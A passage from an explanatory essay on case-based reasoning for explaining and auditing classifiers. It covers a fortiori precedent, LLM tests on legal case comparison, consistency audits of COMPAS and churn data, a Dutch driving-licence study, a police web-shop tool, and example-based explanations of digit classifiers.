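In HYPO, the parties argue about the outcome of the new case, whereas Prakken and Ratsma start from an outcome that a classifier has already produced. Their method needs the classifier's training data and outputs but no access to its internal workings. They therefore claim only to show how a different, more interpretable model could justify the outcome, not how the classifier reached it. They accept that this justification may "fully deviate from the way the prediction model works", so it is not guaranteed to be faithful in the sense used earlier.

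Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. One of her objections to separate explanation systems is that such a system must be worse than the model it explains, since otherwise it could replace that model, and so may lead users away from correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma answer that their method constructs an argument for whatever the classifier has predicted and exposes the assumptions behind it, rather than making a competing prediction.

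That deals with Rudin's objection, but it gives the reviewer an argument for every output, right or wrong. Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win as long as there is a precedent to cite and some reply is available to every distinction. This is partly because they allow empty replies, which assert that a difference doesn't matter without naming anything to offset it. Suppose a new case matches *c1* except that the plaintiff took no security measures. Nothing in the new case replaces or cancels the missing factor, so the proponent can only say that its absence is unimportant.

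Prakken and Ratsma admit that a defence of this kind is weak, but they keep it because it can still warn the user. If the precedents force the opposite outcome, the proponent cannot win without empty replies, and accepting the output would make the case base inconsistent. If a precedent has no relevant differences from the new case, the argument may end at once. A reviewer looking for errors therefore needs to know what the proponent had to assume to win, because a win alone does not show that the output is correct. Prakken and Ratsma did not test the dialogues on users, so it is unknown whether people would read them that way.

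### Factors that interact and factors that vary in strength

The rule also treats factors and dimensions as independent. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example about jogging. Rain may be a reason not to go, and so may heat, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. A program that recorded rain and heat as separate reasons against jogging would rate a hot, wet day as worse than a hot, dry one. Prakken and Ratsma say this assumption may make their method less suitable for explaining models in which features interact, as they do in many of the classifiers that people most want explained.

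Somebody also has to know in advance which side each factor favours. Experts can judge this in trade-secret law. For ordinary datasets, Prakken and Ratsma took the direction from each feature's correlation with the outcome, which can mislead when features interact. In their example, a mushroom's purple colour suggests that it is edible only if it is also large. Their model also cannot represent features that lack a single direction, such as blood pressure, where high and low values can both indicate disease while normal values indicate health.

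An earlier method by Kristijonas Čyras and colleagues records which factors a case has, but not which side each one favours. Suppose a stored case has the same outcome as the focus case and all the same factors, plus one more against that outcome. The stored case justifies the new result a fortiori, since the same side won with a weaker case. The method would leave that precedent out of the explanation because it can't distinguish a factor against the outcome from one in favour.

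Bench-Capon has raised a further problem for models that use a hierarchy, which arises when one factor is replaced with another. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) discuss it in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, using another decision from Jo and Jack's household. Max has folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and Jo lets him have ice cream. Emma has made her bed but interrupted her teacher. If Jo's decision means that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, Jack has to give Emma ice cream too. Bench-Capon objects that Jack might reasonably think interrupting a teacher is worse than being inattentive.

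Prakken and van Woerkom reply that behaviour at school should then be a dimension, which has degrees, rather than a factor. Emma's case is then weaker than Max's on that dimension, even if making a bed tidies a room more than folding clothes does, so Jack can refuse without contradicting Jo. The same change would work for bribery and deception, but someone would have to rank the questionable means by how bad they are. The disagreement would then be about how to describe the cases, and a reviewer who sees only the dialogue may not notice it.

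### Can language models distinguish cases?

CATO depended on people to read each judgment and identify its factors. Language models could do some of that work, and perhaps compare the cases as well. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models compared cases using CATO's factors and hierarchy. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and gave the models the factors rather than a judgment. A conventional program worked out the correct answers using fixed rules.

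In one illustration, a company sues a former employee who knew that the information was confidential. The company had no security measures and had waived confidentiality. In the precedent, a company lost because it had no security measures. The waiver is new, but it helps the employee, so it gives the company no reason to avoid the precedent. The employee's knowledge is a distinction, and it is significant because nothing in the precedent supported the claim that the defendant had notice of confidentiality.

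Each task had 253 test items. All six models found every distinction in every pair of cases. In another task, the models judged whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a given distinction. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored between 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (GPT-5) on this task. On the hardest task, listing all the significant distinctions in a pair, they scored between 11% and 34%, with GPT-5 at 23%. The sixth model, a version of Qwen3 without the reasoning step, scored 30% on the emphasise-or-downplay task and zero on the hardest.

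Strict scoring does not fully explain the drop on the hardest task, where one missing or extra distinction made the whole answer wrong. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged each of eight distinctions correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, it would have got about half the lists right.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models tended to use more tokens (the units of text a model generates) on the answers they got wrong. On the middle task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer on its wrong answers. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better. A designer who already has the factors and the hierarchy doesn't need a language model for this step, since the program that marked the answers can rank the distinctions.

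Real judgments are harder to work from. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on cases in which a court had explicitly overruled an earlier decision. The models could recognise that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one, but they could do this from the dates alone, without understanding the legal argument. They also did worse on older opinions.

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's factors inside three small open models. They generated nearly 8,000 short passages, most of them built around a single factor, and trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked almost perfectly for all 26 factors in all three models. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words did nearly as well, so the result does not show that the models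 represent the legal ideas behind the wording.

CATO has one factor for a product that somebody could reverse-engineer and another for a product that the defendant did reverse-engineer. Zhang and Ashley also searched for the single internal feature that best detected each factor. For the smallest model, they list the same feature number for both factors, which suggests that the feature responded to the topic of reverse-engineering and not to whether anyone had done it. The other two models had a separate feature for each.

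## Recidivism data: do precedents flag wrong predictions?

Researchers have also applied the a fortiori rule to datasets of customers and defendants, which are much larger than CATO's case base. If the rule works on them, a reviewer could use a simple check on a prediction: look for a forcing precedent, which is a stored case with the predicted outcome and no relevant differences from the focus case. If there isn't one, the prediction deserves a closer look.

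### Right and wrong predictions

Prakken and Ratsma tried this check on two public datasets in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. Churn describes about 7,000 customers of a fictional telecom company, 27% of whom cancelled their subscriptions. Admission describes 500 applicants to master's programmes. Prakken and Ratsma split each dataset into five parts and predicted the outcomes in each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Then they counted how often a forcing precedent supported the predicted outcome.

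| | Churn, 500 customers | Churn, all customers | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions with a forcing precedent | 75.55% | 96.88% | 95.09% |
| Wrong predictions with a forcing precedent | 59.34% | 93.51% | 68.75% |
| Wrong predictions without one | 40.66% | 6.49% | 31.25% |

Right predictions had a forcing precedent more often than wrong ones in all three tests, but looking for predictions without one misses most errors. For the 500 customers, the percentages work out to a forcing precedent for 309 of 409 right predictions and 54 of 91 wrong ones. A reviewer who double-checked every prediction without a forcing precedent would look at 137 predictions and find 37 of the 91 errors. About 27% of those 137 predictions would be wrong, compared with 18% of all 500.

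The check does better on Admission, where the percentages appear to correspond to 32 errors. The reviewer would look at 33 predictions and find 10 errors, a rate of 30% compared with 6% overall. The other 22 errors would have a supporting precedent. With so few errors, these rates could easily differ in another sample.

On the full Churn dataset, a forcing precedent gives a reviewer almost no reassurance, because 94% of the wrong predictions have one too. The absence of a forcing precedent is a fair warning sign, since it is about twice as common among wrong predictions as among right ones, but it would alert the reviewer to only about one error in fifteen.

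Prakken and Ratsma also calculated how often precedents would support the predictions if every prediction were wrong. The figures were about 16% in the small Churn sample and 20% in Admission, compared with 59% and 69% for the errors the classifiers actually made. The difference probably arises because classifiers tend to err on people who resemble those with the other outcome, who are also the people for whom the data contain misleading precedents. Testing the check on arbitrary wrong answers would therefore make it look much better at catching errors than it is.

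### Why more precedents make the check weaker

Adding cases to a case base can create new forcing precedents but never removes one. In a consistent case base this does no harm, because no focus case can have precedents that force both outcomes. Prakken and Ratsma also used a dataset of mushrooms, whose features almost determine whether a mushroom is edible. This dataset stayed almost 99% consistent when they increased it from 500 mushrooms to all 8,124, while the consistency of the Churn dataset dropped from 84% to 48%.

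Suppose a customer had strong reasons to leave the company but stayed. Under the a fortiori rule, her case forces the prediction "will stay" for everyone with no more reason to leave than she had. A sample of 500 may not include her, but the full file includes both her and satisfied customers who left, and together these cases force both predictions for many ordinary customers. Removing the 798 most inconsistent customers, about 11% of the file, makes the rest consistent, though the removed records may be accurate.

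Conflict between precedents could serve as a warning. On the full Churn data, the classifier scored 0.891 on consistent cases and 0.722 on inconsistent ones, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Prakken and Ratsma therefore think telling users about inconsistency could help. But they used the customers' true outcomes to sort the cases into consistent and inconsistent, and a reviewer would not know those outcomes. The reviewer could see only whether precedents force both outcomes, and the paper's figures imply that this happens for at least 43% of the customers. Such a warning would be too common to do much to direct the reviewer's attention.

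### One woman and nearly 5,000 others

COMPAS is a program that authorities across the United States have used to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of people it had scored in Broward County, Florida, including whether each reoffended within two years. Van Woerkom and colleagues treated each person as a case and used whether the person reoffended, not the program's score, as the verdict. They described each person by age, sex, seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and prior offences.

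Removing duplicates left 5,873 cases, of which only 8% were consistent. For each of the other cases, about 5,400, another person's record, used as a precedent, forces the opposite of the actual outcome.

To find the cause, they looked for landmarks. A landmark is a case whose outcome no other case in the case base forces, so it sets a new precedent. Ordinary cases add nothing to what the landmarks already force. There were 88 landmarks, and the two below controlled the most cases.

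| | Landmark for reoffending | Landmark for not reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 49, female | 23, male |
| Charge | misdemeanour | felony |
| Days in jail | 0 | 70 |
| Days in custody | 0 | 70 |
| Prior offences | 0 | 11 |
| Cases whose outcome it forces | nearly 5,000 | 4,036 |

Van Woerkom and colleagues assumed that risk is higher for men, younger people, and those with more serious charges, more priors or more days in jail or custody. Apart from her age, the woman is at the lowest-risk end of every dimension. Everyone aged 49 or under is therefore at least as strong a case for reoffending as she was, so the rule predicts that they will all reoffend. It is wrong about roughly four-fifths of the people who did not reoffend. The young man's record makes the rule predict "will not reoffend" for anyone aged 23 or over with no more than 11 priors and no more than 70 days in jail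 or custody, but 1,765 of these people did reoffend.

Both landmarks apply to a 30-year-old man with two priors who spent no time in jail, so a reviewer could find a forcing precedent for either prediction. Under the a fortiori rule, more surprising cases control more of the other cases. A nearest-neighbour program would handle these two landmarks better, because it would retrieve the woman's case only for people much like her.

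### Consistent labels

Van Woerkom and colleagues then tested whether the labels caused the inconsistency. They kept only age and priors, which left 1,342 distinct cases, 4% of them consistent. They then replaced the record of whether each person reoffended with the output of a simple risk rule that other researchers had extracted from the same data. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and anyone with more than three priors. The relabelled data contained 907 distinct cases and were fully consistent, with six landmarks.

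| Landmark | Label | Whom it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Age 21, 1 prior | low | anyone at least 21 with at most 1 prior |
| Age 24, 3 priors | low | anyone at least 24 with at most 3 priors |
| Age 20, no priors | high | anyone aged 20 or under |
| Age 23, 2 priors | high | anyone aged 23 or under with at least 2 priors |
| Age 68, 4 priors | high | anyone aged 68 or under with at least 4 priors |
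| Age 75, 5 priors | high | anyone aged 75 or under with at least 5 priors |

A reviewer could read these six cases and understand almost the whole rule, except how it treats very old people with long records. The rule counts an 80-year-old with six priors as high risk, but no landmark covers him because the data included nobody that old with more than three priors.

The perfect consistency score was guaranteed. The risk rule never rates someone as less risky for being younger or having more priors, so its labels cannot conflict. Labelling everyone high risk would be just as consistent. Consistency therefore shows that the labels could have come from a rule of this kind, but not that the rule predicts well.

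A case base can also be consistent because its precedents hardly ever apply. If no case forced the outcome of any other, consistency would be 100% and the precedents would be useless as a check. The Churn results depended on how the researchers decided each feature's direction, meaning which outcome it favours. Prakken and Ratsma looked at the features one at a time. When van Woerkom and colleagues estimated all the directions together, consistency rose from 59% to 96%, which they took as a sign that the new method was better. (Their starting figure is higher than 48% because they had removed duplicates.) But the number of landmarks, cases whose outcome no other case forces, also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010. Under the new directions, 86% of the customers therefore have no precedent that could flag a wrong prediction.

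### Authority and evidence

Van Woerkom and colleagues explain the poor result on the original data by noting that an older woman's new offence has very little influence on what other people do later. A court's decision, by contrast, helps determine the right answer in later cases. Before *MacPherson*, New York lawyers could reasonably argue that a car maker owed nothing to a driver it had never dealt with. The decision made it wrong for trial judges in the state to accept that argument on the same facts.

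The record of the 49-year-old woman has no such authority. Although it is accurate, the best prediction for the next woman like her may still be that she will not reoffend. Her record is one piece of evidence about people like her, and how much it should count depends on whether the others reoffended.

An experiment with a different case-based method shows the benefit of weighing records together. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) also used the COMPAS data. They reduced each person's record to yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person was 21 or younger. Many people then had identical descriptions but different outcomes. They tried keeping these contradictory cases, removing them, and giving everyone with the same description the most common outcome. Averaged over the settings they tried, accuracy was 49.1% with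 the contradictions kept, 57.3% with them removed and 64.1% with the majority outcome. With well-chosen settings, the method reached 66.3%, close to the 67.6% of an ordinary decision tree.

Taking the majority outcome makes sense when cases serve as evidence, but not when they are binding precedent. The ruling in *Slaughter* prevailed over every lower-court decision that had followed *Humphrey's Executor*, however many there were.

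### Labels that record a judgment

Many training labels record somebody's decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan or a magistrate's decision on bail. These labels fall between a court's ruling and a record of behaviour. We can reasonably expect an official to treat a stronger application at least as well as a weaker one, so a conflict between two decisions is worth raising with whoever made them. But an earlier refusal may have been a mistake, so it does not justify a later one unless the institution has committed to following its earlier decisions.

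Prakken and Ratsma suggest that admissions data should be more consistent than customer data, because admissions staff at similar institutions share values while customers want different things. The full datasets fit this, with consistency of 80% for Admission and 48% for Churn. But when both had 500 cases, Churn was slightly more consistent, at 84%. One possible reason is that Churn has 21 features and Admission only 7. With more features, one case is less likely to be at least as strong as another on all of them, so fewer precedents apply and fewer conflicts arise.

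The Admission dataset is a poor test of human judgment. Its labels come from estimated chances of admission, which Prakken and Ratsma converted to yes or no using a threshold of one half. The dataset's creator also wrote that values had been "entered manually with no specific pattern".

Even a decision-maker who never makes a mistake can look inconsistent under the a fortiori rule. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested 99,988 invented claims for a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. A computer labelled every claim by the same conditions, but consistency was only 71% with one way of setting the directions and 49% with the other. The conditions require the hospital to be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. A long distance therefore helps some claimants and hurts others, which the rule cannot represent. When the researchers dropped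 distance, type of patient and sex, and relabelled the claims by the remaining conditions, consistency rose to 100%.

Someone who finds two conflicting decisions by an official should therefore first check whether a feature can favour either outcome, or whether the file omits something the official knew. In a 2025 dissertation, van Woerkom proposes measuring the consistency of bail decisions by magistrates in two Pennsylvania counties. Low consistency could mean that individual magistrates were erratic, that each applied their own standard consistently, or that they heard facts in court that never reached the dataset. Comparing each magistrate's decisions only with that magistrate's other decisions would help to separate the first two explanations.

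### Checking COMPAS's own scores

A single program should be more consistent than thousands of defendants or a group of magistrates, because it applies the same formulas to everyone. In *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) examined COMPAS's scores and recommended supervision levels. They extended the a fortiori rule to outputs with more than two values, so that a person who is at least as risky as another on every input must not get a lower score.

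The company behind COMPAS has described its risk scales as regression models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Van Woerkom proves that such a model always obeys the rule, even if it then converts the sum with a formula that only rises or only falls. If one person is at least as risky as another on every input, each term in the first person's sum is at least as large, and so is the total. Inconsistent scores would therefore disprove the company's description, if the auditor has all the inputs and knows which way each one counts.

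The raw scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court were all 0% consistent. Van Woerkom thinks this is most likely because the public data lack some of the inputs. The score for general reoffending, for example, also depends on a measure of drug problems. Two people who look alike in the data may differ in that measure, so there may be a good reason for their scores to differ. Another possible reason is that COMPAS does not use age in the simple way the company describes, as other researchers have argued. The consistency measure is also strict, because it counts even a tiny reversal between two raw scores as a conflict. The 0% therefore does not show that the scores are arbitrary, but an overseer could ask the company for the missing inputs and run the test again.

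The supervision recommendations were far more consistent. COMPAS recommends a level from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores, so the auditors had nearly all the inputs. The recommendations were 81% consistent with the raw scores and 100% consistent with the decile scores. A decile score ranks a person's raw score from 1 to 10 against a comparison sample, called a norm group. A New York manual explains how COMPAS calculates the supervision level, and its description matches the Broward recommendations. An overseer could use the manual to recalculate a recommendation and see which score produced it.

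The rise in consistency from 81% to 100% revealed a problem with the decile scores. Sorting raw scores into ten bands treats some different scores as equal, so more people count as at least as risky as someone else. Van Woerkom proves that this can create conflicts but cannot remove any, so consistency should have stayed the same or fallen.

| | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| General reoffending: raw score (decile) | 0.14 (7) | 0.11 (8) |
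| Violent reoffending: raw score (decile) | −0.95 (9) | −1.21 (8) |
| Failure to appear: raw score (decile) | 21 (3) | 19 (3) |
| Recommended supervision level | 3 | 4 |

A has the higher raw score on all three scales but a lower supervision level, which is a conflict. The conflict disappears on the decile scores, because B ranks higher for general reoffending. But A's raw score of 0.14 could not rank below B's 0.11 if both were ranked against the same norm group. The 2024 paper describes such conversions from raw scores to deciles as errors in the dataset. Van Woerkom's dissertation attributes them to the use of several norm groups.

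The company does not publish its norm groups, so van Woerkom reconstructed them. He linked each pair of assessments whose conversions contradicted each other, then sorted the assessments so that no linked pair was in the same group. This took three groups for general reoffending, three for failure to appear and one for violent reoffending. Some of the groups were more than 99.5% male, although the sorting program had no data on sex, so the company probably used separate norms for men. Under the reconstructed cut-offs, A's raw score of 0.14 converted to a decile of 7 in an almost entirely male group, but would have converted to a 9 in the largest group.

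Some agencies see only "low", "medium" or "high". They would see A rated as a medium risk of general reoffending and B as a high risk, although A's raw score is higher. Many studies, including ProPublica's original analysis, compared deciles across norm groups as if they were on one scale. An overseer can avoid this mistake by asking which norm group each decile is based on, or by comparing the raw scores.

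## Dutch driving licences: similarity and precedent compared on the same decisions

Van Woerkom used the a fortiori rule to audit scores that another program produced. The rule can also make predictions, and a study of the Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification compared it with nearest-neighbour retrieval on the same applicants.

The Office decides whether driving licence applicants are healthy enough to drive. Clear rules settle many applications automatically, and a medical expert decides the rest. The Office was reluctant to use machine learning, whose decisions are hard to explain, and wanted to know whether past cases could support its experts instead. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken (2024), in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, tested this on 30,584 past cases. A case file may contain yes-or-no entries, eyesight scores from 0 (blind)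 to 3 (exceptional), dates such as the onset of diabetes, and free-text notes.

### How each method treats an applicant

The similarity method compares two files entry by entry and gives each pair of entries a difference between 0 and 1. If only one file has an entry, the difference is 1. For two numbers, it is the gap divided by their sum, and for two dates, it is the gap in days divided by 10,000. Two different notes under the same heading always differ by 0.75, whatever their content. The program then copies the decision from the file with the smallest overall difference. As with age and prior offences, the formula determines how much a difference in one fact counts relative to a difference in another. Three years between two dates count about as much as the gap between eyesight scores of 0.4 and 0.5.

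The precedent method applies the a fortiori rule. It forces "fit" for anyone at least as healthy in every respect as someone the Office passed, and "unfit" for anyone no healthier in any respect than someone it refused. Nouwens and colleagues estimated from the data whether each entry counts towards "fit" or "unfit", and an expert at the Office corrected the results. Free text has no such direction, so they could apply the rule only to the 15,843 files without free text.

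The combination predicts the forced decision if precedents force exactly one. Otherwise it copies the most similar file.

Suppose the Office has only two past cases, described by an eyesight score for each eye. Anna scores 0.5 in the left eye and 0.8 in the right, and Bram scores 0.35 and 0.7. These scores are invented and are not medical standards.

| Past case | Left eye | Right eye | Decision | Average difference from Anna | Average difference from Bram |
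|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.4 | fit | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | unfit | **0.13** | **0.07** |

Q is the nearest case to both applicants, so both are unfit under the similarity method. But Anna sees better than P with each eye, so she must pass under the precedent method, and she also passes under the combined method. Bram's left eye is worse than P's and better than Q's, so neither case settles his result under the precedent method. The combined method then uses the nearest case, Q, and he fails.

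### The results

Nouwens and colleagues set aside 7,646 of the cases for testing, excluded 16, and compared each method's predictions with the experts' decisions on the other 7,630. Precedents forced a single decision in 2,926 of them. Of the other 4,704 (62%), 2,657 were files with free text, and in the remaining 2,047 precedents forced either both decisions or neither. To score the precedent method on every case, the researchers gave it a default answer, "fit" in one version and "unfit" in the other.

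| Method | Agreement with the experts | Called fit, expert said unfit | Called unfit, expert said fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 91.8% | 387 | 239 |
| Combination | 91.2% | 360 | 309 |
| Precedent, default "fit" | 69.6% | 2,186 | 132 |
| Precedent, default "unfit" | 63.9% | 52 | 2,702 |

According to the paper's abstract, the combination is the most accurate method, but similarity alone was correct on 43 more cases. In the master's thesis behind the study, Nouwens (2024) acknowledges that the combination does not outperform similarity.

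The precedent method's low scores come mostly from its default answers. Where precedents forced one decision, that decision matched the expert's 93.7% of the time. The published counts also show how the similarity method performed on each kind of case, assuming it gave each applicant the same answer on its own as it did in the combination.

| Kind of case | Number | Precedent agreed with the expert | Similarity agreed with the expert |
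|---|---|---|---|
| One decision forced | 2,926 | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| Both or neither forced | 2,047 | no single answer | 94.1% |
| Free text in the file | 2,657 | not applicable | 86.3% |

So the combination did worse because it let precedents overrule the nearest case. Nouwens and colleagues mainly blame inconsistency, since only 54.5% of the files the rule could use were consistent. The Office's experts also found that the researchers had given some entries the wrong direction.

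Overall agreement treats wrongly passing a driver and wrongly refusing one as equally bad. Compared with similarity, the combination passed 27 fewer people whom the experts had judged unfit, but refused 70 more whom they had judged fit. The combination is therefore the better method if a wrong pass is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

### What the experts would see

The study tested only the algorithms. In their conference slides, Nouwens and colleagues wrote that they "did not compare with humans or test usefulness". The paper also does not describe a screen, but each method determines what a screen could show.

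With similarity alone, the expert handling Anna's application would see Q, a refused applicant with an equally good right eye and a weaker left one. The method does not account for which values mean better eyesight, so it could not show the expert that the difference favours Anna. With the precedent method, the expert would see P and could check that Anna is at least as healthy on every entry. For Bram, the combination would show Q, but Nouwens and colleagues suggest that the directions could still help to explain a prediction based on similarity. The screen might show that Bram's left eye is better than Q's and his right eye worse, so the expert would know which differences to weigh.

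High agreement with past decisions does not mean that a tool would help experts catch errors. If experts had refused people for years over a condition that does not affect driving, every method would learn to refuse them too, and agreement would be high. Nouwens and colleagues argue that accuracy supports the use of such a tool only if the program has the same relevant knowledge as the experts and reasons soundly in the way they do, and if different experts decide alike. The inconsistency in the files casts doubt on whether experts do decide alike.

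In informal conversations, the Office's staff said they particularly valued being alerted to possible inconsistencies and to changes in their decisions over time. The combination discards information useful for this, because it ignores the nearest case whenever precedents force a decision. The published counts imply that the two methods disagreed on at least 97 of the 2,926 forced cases, and that the similarity method contradicted the expert in between 28% and 43% of those disagreements, compared with 5% of all forced cases. Alerting staff when the methods disagree would therefore direct them to cases worth a second look. But these alerts would cover at most 141 of the similarity method's 626 mismatches with the expert, and some of those mismatches may be the expert's mistakes.

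### When facts are missing

The driving study treated a blank entry as the absence of a health problem. In other work, a blank means that nobody has checked yet, and checking takes time. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, extended the a fortiori rule to cases with missing facts. Their program reports whether the precedents already settle the outcome, whatever the missing facts turn out to be. If they do not, it lists the facts that could still affect the outcome.

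Their example comes from the Dutch police, who investigate web shops that may be fraudulent. A trustmark (membership of a certification scheme) and a page of terms and conditions count in a shop's favour. Complaints and a fake payment option (an advertised safe way to pay that does not work) count against it.

| Shop | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
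| A | yes | yes | yes | 10 | trustworthy |
| B | no | no | yes | 5 | untrustworthy |
| C | no | yes | yes | 2 | untrustworthy |
| New shop | no | unknown | unknown | 6 | ? |

If the new shop's payment option is fake, the shop is at least as bad as C on every point, so C forces "untrustworthy". If the option is not fake, B and C don't apply, because both had a fake option, and A cannot force "trustworthy", because it had a trustmark. The outcome is then undecided. Neither result depends on whether the shop has a terms page, so the program recommends trying to make a payment, and the analyst needn't look for the terms page.

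When each fact's values run in a single order from worse to better, the program checks only the best and worst versions of the case. Trying every combination of missing facts would take 46,656 checks for six unknowns with six possible values each. Here the worst version (no terms page, fake payment option) is untrustworthy and the best is undecided, so the outcome is not yet settled.

A nearest-neighbour program using Euclidean distance would return B for all four combinations of the missing facts, and so predict "untrustworthy" each time. The analyst would have no reason from these results to test the payment option, the one fact that determines whether the precedents support that prediction.

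If the payment option turns out not to be fake, the analyst decides the case and can add it to the case base as a new precedent. A later article, *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2024), also allows precedents to have missing facts. It adds a check on whether the analyst can decide an unsettled case without making the case base inconsistent. Before testing the payment option, the analyst could record the new shop as untrustworthy but not as trustworthy, because a decision of trustworthy would conflict with C if the option proved fake.

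Under the 2023 method, an analyst who disagrees with a forced outcome can leave the new case out of the case base, delete the conflicting precedents, correct their facts, or correct the facts of the new case. Deleting a precedent resembles overruling it, except that a single analyst can do so. Odekerken and colleagues assume that the case base starts out consistent and that its users keep it that way, but the driving-licence files would need a great deal of cleaning before they were consistent.

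### Use by the Dutch police

Odekerken and Bex (2020) described the police tool in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop Classification of Fraudulent Web Shops*. The tool's advice includes the facts it is based on, one comparable shop, and a check that could change the advice, such as making a payment to see whether the money goes to a foreign bank account. The police have shops taken offline if they are judged fraudulent, so an analyst has to check every piece of advice. Odekerken and Bex worried that analysts would rely too much on the tool and miss its mistakes, and included the suggested checks partly to prevent this.

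By 2023 a national police force had implemented a simplified version. According to *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021), the web-shop system itself cannot be published, so outsiders will find it hard to assess. A master's thesis, *Taking down malicious webshops*, tested an interface for it with three analysts and reported fast and accurate decisions. Three people are too few to show whether the suggested checks help analysts catch wrong advice.

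### When no precedent settles the case

A designer can make a nearest-neighbour program abstain by setting a maximum distance, but it will abstain on different cases from the a fortiori rule. Bram differs from Q by only 0.07, so any reasonable limit would let the program refuse him, although neither precedent settles his case. An applicant with a perfect 3.0 in both eyes differs from Q by 0.70 and from P by 0.76. With a limit of 0.5, the program would leave that case undecided, and without a limit it would copy Q and refuse the applicant. Under the a fortiori rule the applicant passes, because they see better than P.

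How well an abstention predicts error depends on the data. In the driving study, decisions based on similarity matched the experts' almost as often when precedent abstained, because past cases forced both decisions or neither (94.1%), as when past cases forced one (95.2%). Free text in the file was a much better predictor of error.

Abstentions were more informative in a study by Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*. They turned Prakken and Ratsma's dialogues into a classifier by removing the empty replies, so that an outcome wins only if the case's strengths outweigh its weaknesses. Some cases then have one justified outcome, and the classifier abstains on the others, which have two or none. In one version, 19% of the customers in the Churn data had exactly one. A random forest was right about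 94% of those customers but only 79% of all customers, so it must have been wrong about roughly a quarter of the rest. Almost all of the rest had two justified outcomes, so the classifier usually abstained because precedents conflicted, not because they were lacking. A reviewer who checked the forest's prediction whenever the classifier abstained would have to check about four predictions in five.

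Peters and colleagues regard a failure to justify either outcome as informative, even if someone then has to choose a default. One benefit for an overseer is knowing that a decision is new. The expert who decides Bram's case sets a standard for later applicants and can record the reasons. If the screen showed only Q and "unfit", the expert might think the Office had already settled the matter.

This works only if the program reports why it has no answer. If no precedent applies, somebody has to make a fresh judgment. If precedents force both decisions, somebody should find out why the Office treated similar people differently. Somebody also has to investigate any missing fact and read any free-text note. The driving study's combination treats Bram, a conflict between precedents and an unreadable note alike, by copying the decision from the nearest file.

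## Digits, dogs and birds: picture examples beside a prediction

The driving-licence study compared algorithms but did not show whether an expert would decide better with a similar case on the screen. Researchers have often tested this with pictures, which people can compare without special training. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) recruited 98 native English speakers to check a neural network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each person judged 36 digits, half of which the network had misread. Each digit appeared beside three training examples of the class the network had predicted, and participants rated how correct the prediction was on a five-point scale. One group saw the examples nearest to the digit, while the other saw examples typical of the predicted class.

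| | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong outputs (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right outputs | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| True judgements of the output | 65% | 70% |
| False judgements of the output | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

With typical examples, people were more critical of wrong outputs but not of right ones. (The judgements do not add up to 100%, presumably because ratings in the middle of the scale counted as neither.) The effect is modest, since five percentage points more true judgements is about two more digits out of 36, and wrong outputs still got an average rating halfway between 2 and 3. The groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples or how much they trusted the system.

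### How a close match can hide an error

The nearest examples came from a twin system, which pairs a neural network that makes the predictions with a nearest-neighbour program that finds examples to explain them. Ford and Keane used the version in Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, each of which measures how strongly some visual feature is present. For each class, it multiplies each activation by a weight to get that feature's contribution, and these contributions largely determine the class's score. The nearest-neighbour program measures distance between contributions, so features that hardly affect the prediction have little influence on which examples it picks. Because the network's weights determine how much each feature counts, this avoids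 the difficulty with ages in years and decades.

In an invented example, a network misreads a carelessly written 4 as a 9, and the twin program searches the training data for similar 9s.

| Image | Closed loop (weight 3) | Straight stem (weight 2) | Slant (weight 0.1) | Distance using activations | Distance using contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The misread 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | – |
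| An odd 9 with a gap in its loop | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | **0.07** |
| An ordinary 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.50** | 1.50 |

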